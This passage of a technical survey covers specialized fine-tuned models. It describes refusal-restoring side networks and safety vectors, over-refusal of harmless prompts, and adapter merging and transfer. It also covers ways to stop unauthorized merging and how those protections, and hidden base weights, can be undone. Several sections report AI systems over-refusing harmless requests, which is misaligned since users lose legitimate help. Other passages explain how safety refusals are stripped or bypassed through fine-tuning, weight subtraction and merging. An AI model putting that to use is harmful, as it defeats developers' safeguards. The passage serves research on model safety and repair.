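*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the specialist's weights unchanged and attaches a small network that determines which requests to refuse. The paper reports that this network adds 3–4% to the model's size. The network takes the specialist's internal activations for each prompt as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 are refused, and the specialist answers the rest.

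Training a side network for every specialist would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues use another network to generate the side network's weights. They first trained side networks for 18 fine-tuned versions of a base model, then trained the generator to produce suitable weights from a specialist's average activations on 50 prompts from its own field. The generator can produce a side network for a new specialist of the same base model in less than a minute, without further training.

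The researchers tested specialists that were not used to train the generator, 12 made from Llama 3 8B and 12 from Qwen2 7B. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. With HyperSafe, the rate was below 1% for every specialist on all three tests. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama 3 and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen2.

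Two specialists lost more than those averages suggest. The Llama 3 specialist for classifying news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and one for general instructions fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. The specialist answers every unflagged prompt exactly as before, so most of the losses probably came from the side network refusing harmless prompts. For the news classifier, that would be about one article in thirty.

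HyperSafe works more like a filter than a repair because it leaves the specialist model's own refusals as weak as before. Anyone who runs that model without the side network gets the same weak refusals.

### What a good refusal score proves

A model can get a perfect score on harmful requests by refusing everything, so developers also need to measure task accuracy. When Aliev and colleagues left out part of the training on harmless prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 0.1% to 0.0%, but average task accuracy fell from 61.6% to 48.9%.

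Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and ordinary task questions catch only its most obvious cases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, made of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Among harmless requests, these are the most likely to be refused after a repair. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that training a model to refuse toxic prompts also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) identifies stock refusal phrases in the training examples as a significant cause of over-refusal. Neither the RESTA nor the HyperSafe experiments included a test like XSTest or OR-Bench, so their low rates of unsafe answers could partly reflect excessive caution.

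A restored model that refuses more often than the original is worth checking. Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests before Seth and colleagues fine-tuned it on maths, and 77.5% afterwards. Adding a safety vector raised the rate to 96.7%, a gain of 19.2 percentage points, when fine-tuning had lowered it by only 2.8.

A model can also appear safe on one set of harmful requests and unsafe on another. The medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The language of the requests matters too. After adapter tuning, RESTA reduced unsafe answers to the Chinese version of CatQA only from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original Llama 2.

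General safety tests can miss risks specific to a specialized model's job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, which lowered its refusal rate on general harmful requests from 91.5% to 87.5%. A weight repair raised the rate to 93.5%, above its original level. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate from 8.3% to zero, and the repair raised it only to 4.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 24 prompts, in which case the repair restored only one refusal. The assistant had refused very few of these prompts even before fine-tuning, so a lender would need new safeguards in addition to restoring the original refusals.

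Developers need to choose the strength of a repair as carefully as its coverage. When Seth and colleagues added a safety vector to their medical model at full strength, its refusal rate fell to 13.5% and its medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A developer should therefore choose the vector's coefficient by testing the model on all of specialist questions, harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, in the languages that users will write in. The final test should use categories of harm that were not used to make the vector.

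Even a repair that passes testing may not last. Anyone who holds the weights can subtract a behavior that was added as a weight difference. The next update can also remove refusals that the owner wants to keep. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra training on 256 safety examples, which reduced its unsafe answers to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the share of unsafe answers to 85.7%, higher than for the model without the extra training. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reusable safety adapter for models that developers update repeatedly, but each updated model would still need retesting.

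## Attaching, removing and swapping adapters

An operator can remove HyperSafe's side network at any time, because attaching it never changes the specialist's weights. The same is true of an ordinary LoRA adapter that hasn't been merged into its base model. Detaching the adapter restores the whole general model, with no coefficient to choose.

### What happens when the model runs

With an unmerged adapter, each adapted layer computes two terms from its input $x$ and adds them:

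$$y = Wx + s\,B(Ax)$$

Here $s$ is the adapter's fixed scaling factor. Leaving out the second term detaches the adapter. Training never changed $W$, so the output is then exactly the base model's. Loading another pair of thin matrices gives a different specialist. Detaching the adapter restores the model it was trained on, so if that was a raw pretrained model, the result won't be a good assistant.

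If the operator merges the adapter into $W$ instead, subtracting it later recovers $W$, apart from occasional rounding errors. An operator who has neither the adapter file nor a copy of the base can't separate the adapter's contribution from the original weights. Rounding can also weaken the specialist. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so merging loses any change smaller than half a step.

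Detaching an adapter restores the general model's abilities but removes the specialized ones, so the operator has to know which abilities each request needs. Some requests need both: when asked for two names of an animal, NatureLM-audio did best with its adapter at reduced strength.

When each request needs only one specialist, a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory alongside many adapters. It computes $Wx$ for all the requests together, then adds the small second term separately for each. Some hardware makes swapping harder. Apple's Neural Engine, a processor for AI calculations, runs programs with the weights compiled into them, so changing a weight normally means recompiling the program. *Orion* (2026) passes $A$ and $B$ to the program as inputs, so an operator can swap adapters without recompiling.

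### Apple's adapters

Apple (2025) describes a language model with about 3 billion weights that runs on the user's device, with adapters that power individual features. The company reports that better general post-training of the base model improved every feature, so the narrow features evidently still used the base model's general abilities while their adapters were attached.

Apple also used adapters to repair damage from compression. It stored most of the on-device model's weights in 2 bits each instead of 16, then froze those weights and trained LoRA adapters on the same data mix as the base model. The finished model scored 64.4 on MMLU and 82.3 on IFEval, compared with 67.8 and 85.1 before compression. These scores reflect all the compression steps together, so the adapters' own contribution is unknown.

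For its larger server model, Apple moved the strongest directions of each adapted matrix into the adapter before compressing the rest. Detaching that adapter would remove some of the most important parts of the general model. An adapter therefore doesn't always just add a narrow skill to a complete general model. Apple also included safety data when training its feature adapters, so replacing one adapter with another also replaces part of the safety training.

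Merging a typical adapter into the compressed device model would have erased nearly all of the adapter. The model stores each weight in two bits, which allow only four values, spaced one unit apart on the model's internal scale. Rounding a merged weight to the nearest of these values undoes any change smaller than half a unit.

In 2025 Apple let app developers train their own rank-32 adapters. Each took about 160 megabytes, according to *Training Custom Adapters*, a guide for developers. The base model's three billion weights took about 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, so five adapters needed more space than the model. Each adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple updated it.

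Apple has since withdrawn this option. Its *Foundation Models adapter training* page warns that the last version of the toolkit doesn't work with version 27 or later of its operating systems, and a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, confirms that support has ended. When Apple introduced its third generation of models in June 2026, it mentioned adapters only for image editing, such as reframing a photo. It is unclear whether the new models' text features still use adapters.

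The most powerful of the new on-device models instead keeps its 20 billion weights in flash storage and loads a selection into working memory for each prompt, using 1 to 4 billion at a time. This saves memory much as swapping adapters does, but Apple trained the parts as one model, so there is no separate general model to go back to.

### HyperRepair

A second attachment can restore general abilities while the specialist's own adapter stays in place. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a side network, much as *HyperSafe* (Aliev and colleagues) does for refusals. HyperRepair's network changes the answer itself, whereas HyperSafe's only determines whether to refuse a prompt.

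The side network has six narrow layers that read the specialist's activations at six depths. From these it computes a correction, which it adds to the specialist's activations just before the model chooses the next token:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h_{\text{specialized}} + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the prompt $x$. It should be near 1 for general prompts and near 0 for prompts from the specialist's field. Values below 0.1 are treated as zero, which leaves the specialist's answer unchanged. The side network has 9.57 million weights for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.56 million for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 0.13% of each model.

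Tang and colleagues produce a side network for a new specialist as follows:

1. Train separate side networks for nine other specialists made from the same raw pretrained model. Labelled general questions teach each network its corrections, and unlabelled prompts from the specialist's field teach the gate when to stay closed.
2. Give each specialist and the raw model the same 150 general prompts. For every layer, average the difference between their activations at the last token of the prompt. These averages form the specialist's "fingerprint".
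3. Train a generator to turn a fingerprint into the weights of a side network. It learns both to reproduce the nine trained networks and to make its own networks answer correctly.
4. Compute the new specialist's fingerprint and run the generator once. This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and needs no data from the new specialist's field.

The main test used three specialists from each raw model, all of them left out of the generator's training. One sorted contract clauses, one answered questions about a passage, and one classified the intent of requests to a voice assistant, such as playing music. The intent classifier made from Qwen2.5-7B lost the most.

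| | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Intent classifier | 61.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| CorDA | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| FAPM | 68.2 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 49.5 |
| FLOW | 69.6 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 55.1 |
| HyperRepair | 64.8 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 23.2 | 55.5 |

Of the three alternatives, FAPM prunes the weight changes after fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. The other two have to be in place from the start of training. CorDA chooses the adapter's starting values to protect existing knowledge, and FLOW gives more weight to examples that the pretrained model already handles well.

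On this specialist, FLOW nearly tied with HyperRepair and did better on MMLU and MBPP. But FLOW's contract classifier averaged 35.5, far below the 52.7 of ordinary fine-tuning. Across all three Qwen specialists, HyperRepair averaged 61.2 and the best alternative, FAPM, averaged 57.0. On Llama, the corresponding averages were 51.2 for HyperRepair and 48.7 for CorDA.

Tang and colleagues report that the repaired models reached 93.4% of the raw models' general score and retained 99.5% of the specialists' domain score. The first figure overstates the repair, because the specialists already had about 83% of the raw models' general score before it. HyperRepair closed about three quarters of the gap on Qwen and half of it on Llama. Llama's MMLU score hardly recovered. It had fallen from 64.0 to between 23.5 and 33.2, and the repaired models scored between 28.1 and 38.5 on a test where guessing gives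 25.

### Restored or taught?

Some repaired scores are well above the raw model's. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the contract classifier made from it scored 53.8, so there was nothing to restore. HyperRepair still raised the classifier's score to 65.4. The question-answering specialist had lost almost nothing on average, scoring 63.1 compared with the raw model's 63.3, and HyperRepair raised its average to 66.7.

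These gains must come from what the side networks and the generator learned from about 71,000 labelled examples. Nearly all of the examples came from the training sets of the same 15 benchmarks or, for the two code tests, partly from a similar collection. None of the three alternatives learns from labelled benchmark answers in this way, so the comparison favours HyperRepair.

Tang and colleagues also trained one side network for all the specialists, without fingerprints. The Qwen average fell by only 2.24 points, to about 58.9, which is still above FAPM's. Roughly two thirds of the improvement over the unrepaired specialists therefore didn't depend on knowing what a particular specialist had lost.

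The recovery in mathematics is different, because a network with under 10 million weights is far too small to solve 36% of MATH's competition problems by itself. Most of the ability must still have been in the intent classifier, which had probably learned to answer everything with a short label. This is good evidence of suppression, of a kind the refusal experiments mostly lacked. In one worked example, another intent classifier counted 2,520 arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE because it allowed for the repeated E but not the repeated L. With the side network attached, it gave the right answer, 1,260.

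Two further experiments would distinguish teaching from restoration more clearly. Attaching a side network to the raw model, with the same training, would show how much the labelled examples raise scores when no abilities have been lost. Leaving a few benchmarks out of the training data would show whether the repair extends to abilities the training didn't cover.

The main comparison also omits the simpler option of switching the adapter off for general prompts. A gate could have done this, since all the specialists were LoRA adapters on an intact base. If the gate recognized those prompts reliably, the average would match the raw model's, which is 63.3 for Qwen and 57.1 for Llama. Both are higher than HyperRepair's averages, and this option needs no correction network. HyperRepair makes more sense for a specialist with an already merged adapter or one made by full fine-tuning, because running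 the base model beside it would take twice the memory. The experiments don't cover those cases.

Either kind of gate has trouble with requests that are both general and domain-specific, such as a question about a contract that also asks for an unusual format. Keeping the correction fully on for every prompt raised Qwen's general score but lowered its domain score, so a gate that turns it on for these requests may worsen the domain-specific part of the answer.

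### Moving an adapter to a new base

When a publisher replaces the base model, as Apple did with each update, every adapter made for the old one stops working. Three methods from 2025 try to convert an adapter to the new base without any training data. All of them use singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in the layer's input. The matching column of $U$ is the output direction it produces, and the matching number in $\Sigma$ is the strength of that connection. The directions in $U$ and $V$ span the matrix's subspaces, and the methods are meant to place the adapter in the corresponding subspaces of the new model.

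Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, design an adapter for this purpose. It can change only the strengths of the 320 strongest connections in each matrix and can't add new directions. To move it from a source model $s$ to a target $t$, they keep the part that lies within the target's subspaces:

$$\Delta W_t = U_tU_t^\top\,\Delta W_s\,V_tV_t^\top$$

Suppose a layer has two outputs and the target's matrix affects only the first. The formula then reduces an output change of (0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0). If the matrix is square and has full rank, the formula copies the adapter across unchanged. The method therefore depends on the two models already using matching directions, which is likely only if they are closely related.

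The experiments used related models, mostly versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A style adapter moved from version 1.5 to a smaller version made from it scored 0.307 on a measure of image quality and match to the prompt, compared with 0.296 for one trained directly on the smaller model. When the same formula was used to move an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 32, its score fell from 0.315 to 0.247, little better than the 0.238 the smaller model scores with no adapter.

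The second method, ProLoRA, solves most of this problem for ordinary adapters. It splits the adapter into the part inside the source matrix's subspaces and the part outside them, then moves each part to its counterpart in the target (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*). The transferred adapter scored 0.306 on the same model and style.

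Both parts matter. In a test with an origami style on a larger pair of models, ProLoRA produced images closer in style to those of an adapter trained on the target when it moved both parts. The style distance was 0.025 with both parts, 0.134 with only the inside part and 0.212 with only the outside part. It was 0.166 with a copied adapter and 0.239 with no adapter.

ProLoRA loses more performance when it transfers a very small adapter or transfers an adapter more than once. A rank-1 adapter scored 0.126 after the transfer, well below the score of the model with no adapter. Transferring through an intermediate model nearly doubled the style distance for origami, from 0.0025 to 0.0045, but made little or no difference for two other styles.

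The evidence for language models is much thinner. ProLoRA moved an adapter between two versions of TinyLlama, apparently saved after 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of the same training run. On a task of turning data into sentences, the transferred adapter matched one trained on the target model, scoring 0.788 on a measure of word overlap, but copying the adapter unchanged scored 0.763. This is about the easiest case for transfer, because both versions come from late in the same run.

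Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, attempt the harder case of moving adapters between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The evident idea is to describe the adapter using the source's 320 strongest directions and rebuild it from the target's:

$$\Delta W_t = U_t\,(U_s^\top\,\Delta W_s\,V_s)\,V_t^\top$$

(The paper prints a different formula, which multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes when the two models have different widths.) This method ranks each model's directions by strength and pairs those of equal rank. In unrelated models, paired directions may not have the same function.

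Xia and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with up to about 3 billion weights on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They report average gains of 0.848% for transferred adapters and 0.976% for trained ones, but the 16 results in their table average 0.67% and 1.32%. With transferred adapters, Gemma's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 71.4% to 75.2% and Llama's from 68.4% to 70.7%, and these two results account for four fifths of the total gain from transferred adapters. Seven of the other transfers changed the score by 0.02% or less.

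The trained adapters barely improved these models on most tests, so there was hardly anything to transfer. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, is more informative because the trained adapters raised Llama's accuracy by 7.7% and the smallest Qwen model's by 4.0%, relative to their starting scores. The transferred adapters raised them by 0.2% and 0.3%. Farhadzadeh and colleagues had already found in the LoRA-X experiments that the subspaces of different image-model families match poorly, and they regard transfer between families as an open problem.

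A developer with the original training data should therefore retrain the adapter when the base model changes. The converted adapter can still be a useful starting point. When the ProLoRA researchers taught an image model to draw particular objects, 250 training steps from a transferred adapter gave about the same likeness as 1,000 from a random start.

### Keeping an adapter separate or merging it

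| | Separate adapter | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One base and a small file for each specialist | A full-sized model for each specialist |
| Reversibility | Detaching gives back the base exactly | Needs a saved copy of the adapter or the base |
| Speed | A little extra work for every token, but quick swaps | No extra work, but switching means loading a whole model |
| Interference | None between adapters used one at a time | Several changes can conflict in the same weights |

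Keeping adapters separate saves more storage as the number of specialists grows. By Apple's figures, ten features need about 2.4 gigabytes with one shared base and ten adapters, compared with 7.5 gigabytes for ten separate models. For a single specialist, merging the adapter into the base takes slightly less space.

An adapter has few weights, so in theory it adds little computation per token. The delay can be longer than the amount of computation suggests, because starting many small calculations also takes time. An operator should measure the delay on the hardware that will run the model. HyperRepair's side network also has to run for every token.

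Two adapters can interfere when they are active together, even if they are stored in separate files. The layer then computes $Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$, the same result as adding both task vectors to the base model, so the coefficients need the same testing as in a merge. An attached adapter can also suppress the base model's general abilities as much as a merged one, as seen in the intent classifier's maths score.

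Keeping adapters separate suits an operator who has many specialized models and gets few requests that need two of them, or one who expects to need the general model again. Merging suits a single specialized model with heavy traffic, or a product whose users often need several abilities in the same answer. Anyone who merges should keep the adapter file and the exact version of the base model, which cost little to store, so that the merge can be undone. The final tests should use weights in the same number format as the product, since rounding can remove part of a merged adapter.

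## Whether a publisher can stop a model being merged

Anyone who can download a specialized model's full weights can merge them with another model from the same base, even if the publisher doesn't want them to. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) describes a company that releases a specialist under a restrictive license to show what it can do. A free-rider merges it into another model and gets the skill without paying for the training, and the merged model shows little trace of where the skill came from. *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many models on the sharing site Hugging Face carry licenses that forbid commercial use and modified versions. These licenses don't physically prevent anyone from merging the weights.

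A publisher may also want to restrict the model to a narrow use. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can merge models to get around safety limits as well as licenses.

Watermarks can at best show afterwards that somebody merged a model. Since 2025, researchers have tried to make the merge itself fail, so that the protected model works normally alone but any merge that includes it does badly at its task. The methods all assume that the protected model and the model it is merged with come from the same base, since plain merging would usually fail otherwise.

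### Rewriting the weights without changing the function

PaRaMS, Wei and colleagues' method, reorders the model's neurons to put its weights as far as possible from the pretrained model's. This reordering doesn't change the model's output. PaRaMS also rescales weights in the attention layers, where the model multiplies a query by a key to determine how strongly one token affects another.

Suppose a specialist has one query weight and one key weight, and only their product matters.

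| | Query weight | Key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative from the same base | 2.2 | 2.8 | 6.16 |
| Average of the two | 2.1 | 2.9 | 6.09 |
| Specialist, rescaled by 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Average of rescaled specialist and relative | 11.1 | 1.55 | 17.2 |
| Specialist, both signs reversed | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| Average of reversed specialist and relative | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

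Both rewritten specialists behave exactly like the original, but averaging each with the relative gives a product that is almost three times too large in one case and close to zero in the other.

In a real layer, the weights are matrices, and any invertible matrix $A$ can play the part of the 10:

$$(W_QA)(A^{-1}W_K^\top)=W_QW_K^\top$$

PaRaMS uses only matrices that rescale each coordinate separately. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Merge-Lock, which gets $A$ by multiplying a random matrix, a reordering matrix and a rescaling matrix. It treats another pair of attention matrices the same way. In one image classifier, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights 0.3 units from the pretrained model on average. PaRaMS moved them 20 units away and Merge-Lock 270. The owner can give trusted users the matrices so that they can recover the original weights.

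MergeBarrier, a method by Li, Pan and colleagues, reverses the strongest directions in the query and key matrices, much like the sign reversal in the table. It also approximates part of the calculation between attention layers, so the protected model is not quite identical to the original.

Rewriting a model with PaRaMS disrupts ordinary merging. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to classify the emotion in a text, and it was 99.8% accurate with or without PaRaMS. They then merged each version with a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions. After merging, accuracy on emotions was 97.6% without PaRaMS and 21.4% with it. On a second task, classifying tweets, the merged models scored 95.3% without PaRaMS and 35.8% with it.

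Wang and colleagues merged image classifiers in pairs, using eight tasks. The merged models' accuracy averaged 85.1% without protection, 10.2% with PaRaMS and 5.7% with Merge-Lock. Guessing would average about 4.7% on these tasks, so both methods made the merged models useless, and the difference between the methods matters little in practice.

It is less clear how well Merge-Lock would suit current language models. Most of them, including Llama, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position before multiplying the two. $A$ then cancels only if it commutes with those rotations, and most random matrices don't. Wang and colleagues tested Merge-Lock on image classifiers and Flan-T5, which don't use such rotations.

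A bigger problem is that the protection may not last. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, found that a free-rider can undo all three rewrites, after which merging regains up to 97% of its unprotected performance. They also propose a change to fine-tuning that prevented this in their tests. Moving a model out of the region it shares with its relatives may be a weaker barrier in general. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, report using a method meant for independently trained networks to join language models with almost no rise in loss between them.

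### Training a model to fail when merged

The second approach changes what the model learns, so that its skill depends on the exact weights its publisher released. MergeGuard, from Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, does this in two stages:

1. Fine-tune the specialist with a penalty on large weights, which is meant to spread the skill across many small changes.
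2. Find the layers that the specialist can least afford to lose and leave them alone. In the other layers, select the most important weights and subtract a multiple $\beta$ of their task vector.

Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 in all their experiments, which returns the selected weights to their pretrained values. The protected specialist therefore lacks part of its task vector. They argue that the remaining part is enough for the model alone but fails once merging dilutes it or adds conflicting changes.

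The method slightly weakens the specialist. Chen and colleagues put the loss at under 1.5%, but in their results for eight image tasks, average accuracy falls from 94.1% to 92.4%. The classifiers for cars and satellite photos each lose more than 4 points.

The merged scores vary a great deal. After plain averaging, a protected car classifier scored 76.6%, only 5 points below the unprotected merge. The free-rider still gained nothing, because the pretrained model already scored 77.9% without any training on cars. Across four merging methods and eight tasks, only two of the 32 protected merges beat the pretrained model, by 2.5 points at most.

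Protection degraded merged language models more. A merged Gemma 2 scored 69.6% on GSM8K without protection and 1.5% with it, and a merged Mistral fell from 75.7% to zero.

Chen and colleagues also report that MergeGuard disrupts merging more than PaRaMS does, but merged image classifiers still averaged 63.4% accuracy with their version of PaRaMS. Wei and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues each found that PaRaMS reduced the accuracy of such merges to around 5–10%. Chen and colleagues describe PaRaMS in that comparison as only rearranging parameters, so they may have left out the rescaling.

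Jang and colleagues use a simpler idea in their method, TRAP². Merging nearly always changes the strength of each task vector, as when averaging two specialists halves both. TRAP² trains the specialist to work at full strength and fail at any other. With $L(s)$ as the loss when the task vector has strength $s$, training minimizes

$$L(1)-c\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(s)\,L(s)\big]$$

The first term keeps the released model accurate. The second rewards a high loss at strengths drawn at random from a range that excludes values close to 1. The number $c$ balances the two terms, and the weighting $w(s)=1/s$ makes up for the weaker training signal at low strengths. Each training step takes 1.72 times as long as usual, and the publisher has to tune $c$ for each dataset.

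This method also works for a publisher who releases only a LoRA adapter. Rewriting does not, because the rewrites cancel only when they apply to the whole weight matrix, and the free-rider already has the unmodified base. When Jang and colleagues applied PaRaMS to adapters for a small CLIP model, the adapters merged as well as before. Merge-Lock damaged the adapters, reducing their accuracy from 88.1% to 6.3% even without merging. Wei and colleagues had found some protection for Llama 2 adapters, with merged accuracy on emotions falling from 96.1% to 52.7%, but they used a different merging method.

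The table shows accuracy without protection and then with it. The results come from different models and merging set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The image results are averages over eight tasks, with models merged by plain addition.

| Method and model | Alone (%) | Merged (%) | Pretrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS, Llama 2 on emotions | 99.8 / 99.8 | 97.6 / 21.4 | – |
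| Merge-Lock, small CLIP | Unchanged by design | 85.1 / 5.7 | – |
| MergeGuard, large CLIP | 94.1 / 92.4 | 84.5 / 40.3 | 65.1 |
| TRAP², small CLIP, adapters | 88.1 / 88.1 | 48.3 / 23.1 | 42.5 |
| TRAP², small CLIP, full fine-tuning | 87.6 / 87.4 | 50.0 / 28.5 | 42.5 |

The test of TRAP² was easier than it looks from the table. Merging eight unprotected adapters raised accuracy only from 42.5% to 48.3%, so a free-rider had little to gain. But when Jang and colleagues tried 13 ways of merging adapters on each of three image models, every protected merge scored below the pretrained model, even with the coefficient tuned in the free-rider's favor.

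After further training on a little task data, the protected merge of the small CLIP model reached 45.5% and the unprotected one reached 56.9%. The only evidence for language models comes from Llama 3.1 8B adapters trained on two sets of maths problems. On their own, the protected adapters worked about as well as usual, but mixing one of them with another adapter failed over a wide range of coefficients.

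### Withholding the base model

A publisher could instead keep the base model private and release only specialists made from it. Outsiders then couldn't compute a specialist's task vector or mix the specialist with its base.

A publisher that releases only fine-tuned models may still expose the pretrained weights. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered a model's pretrained weights almost exactly from several LoRA-tuned versions of it, even though the adapters had been merged into the weights. They needed 5 versions for each of two image models, and 8 or 12 for the language model Mistral 7B, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. The recovered Mistral's answers were very similar to the original's, so the recovery had undone the preference training that the adapters added.

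This method needs more than one LoRA specialist, and Horwitz and colleagues left recovery from fully fine-tuned models as an open problem. In 2024 they knew of no publisher that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of one foundation model, but a company that sells a dozen LoRA specialists tuned from one private base would meet the method's requirements. *LoREnc* (2026) reports a protection that keeps the recovered weights inaccurate even when an attacker collects many adapters.

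Outsiders who only want the base model's behavior may not need its original weights. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes how a small adapter made an OpenAI model generate text much as a pretrained model would, although the company had not released the base model.

### What a protected model still allows

These defenses make it harder to copy a specialist's skill into another model by adding or averaging weights, but they don't prevent copying through the specialist's outputs. Wei and colleagues trained a new model on the outputs of a protected one and merged the new model instead. The merge reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for a merge with no protection. They consider this approach impractical because it takes more resources than fine-tuning a new specialist, but that argument is weaker when the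 training data are private and others can't repeat the fine-tuning.

None of the methods was designed to remove general ability from the specialist. An exact rewrite can't do so, because the model still computes the same function. MergeGuard moves some weights back to their pretrained values, which is unlikely to make a model narrower. With a TRAP² adapter, the user already has the whole general model and can detach the adapter to use it.

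MergeGuard and TRAP² could still change general abilities by accident, since both alter the training. The main experiments test each unmerged protected model only on its own task, so they can't show whether it forgot more or less than an ordinary specialist. A publisher would need to run the tests for forgetting on both the protected and ordinary versions.

Protection against merging only partly helps a publisher who wants to keep a model narrow. It makes adding an outside skill with a task vector harder, but none of these methods is designed to prevent further training. A user can still try to fine-tune the protected specialist for another job or train a new adapter on top of it.

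Protection also hinders legitimate users who want to repair the model. Mixing a specialist with its base changes the strength of its task vector, and TRAP² trains the model to fail when that happens. If the protection rewrites the model's weights, chat vectors and safety vectors no longer match them. A hospital that found its protected medical model had stopped refusing dangerous requests would have to train an adapter or ask the publisher for a repaired version. Merge-Lock's key avoids this problem for users the publisher trusts. For everyone else, Jang and colleagues suggest including a note with the release saying that the model is meant for use alone and may fail when merged.

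## Judging whether a specialized model is a bounded service

A company that sells its contract-review model as a narrow tool is describing a bounded service, a system that does one job and can't easily be made to do much else. Protecting the model against merging doesn't make this description true, because the model keeps whatever general abilities it had. Whether the description is true depends partly on what abilities remain in the weights and partly on who can change the weights.

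### Drexler's services and Barnett's objection

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, in which developers would build AI systems for particular tasks, including the task of developing new services. General intelligence would be a property of the whole collection, which could produce a service for almost any task. Earlier writers on superintelligence had usually imagined a single agent with its own goals, whereas in Drexler's proposal agents would be one kind of product among others.

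Drexler argued that limiting a service's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge of the world. In his example, a machine translation system does better work if it knows a lot about the subjects of its texts, but it still only translates. He also argued that developers can constrain a system's capabilities by restricting the information and resources that enter or leave it.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of the report but objected that it had neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, which is very wasteful. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate them gradually, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead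 costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Companies could then go from automating almost nothing to almost everything quite quickly.

On this view, most specialized models descend from a few general ones, so a flaw in a general model could carry over to every model made from it. Barnett thought that having so few developers might also make control easier. Developers would still specialize models, mainly to save money, by compressing a fine-tuned model as far as its task allowed. Barnett called this an update to Drexler's model rather than a contradiction of it, and in the discussion that followed described GPT-4 as a bounded service. A critic replied that companies sold language models as services for business reasons, which had little to do with the nature of the models.

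Drexler also revisited the report in 2023 and made a similar concession. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but language models had shown that one general system could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the services picture had held up, because people narrowed these models to particular roles with fine-tuning and prompts, and general ability made that easier. He judged the resulting focus on the task to be flawed but bounded. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than the report had suggested.

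The two disagree less than they first appear to. In Drexler's picture, a service's limits come from the job somebody gives it, not from what its model can do. Evidence that a specialized model still has general abilities therefore counts against the stronger claim that specializing a model makes the model itself narrow, but not against Drexler's view. The compression that Barnett expected might make a model narrow, but Apple's on-device model kept most of its general scores at 2 bits per weight. A much smaller model trained for a single job would more plausibly be narrow, and its different shape would also rule out averaging its weights with the general model's.

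### What cheap restoration shows

The argument against the stronger claim starts from cases where a specialist loses an ability that is then restored with a tiny fraction of the original training. If the ability had really gone, restoring it would have taken about as much training as teaching it the first time. By this reasoning, the specialist must have kept the ability, and its narrow skill was never separate from the general model's abilities.

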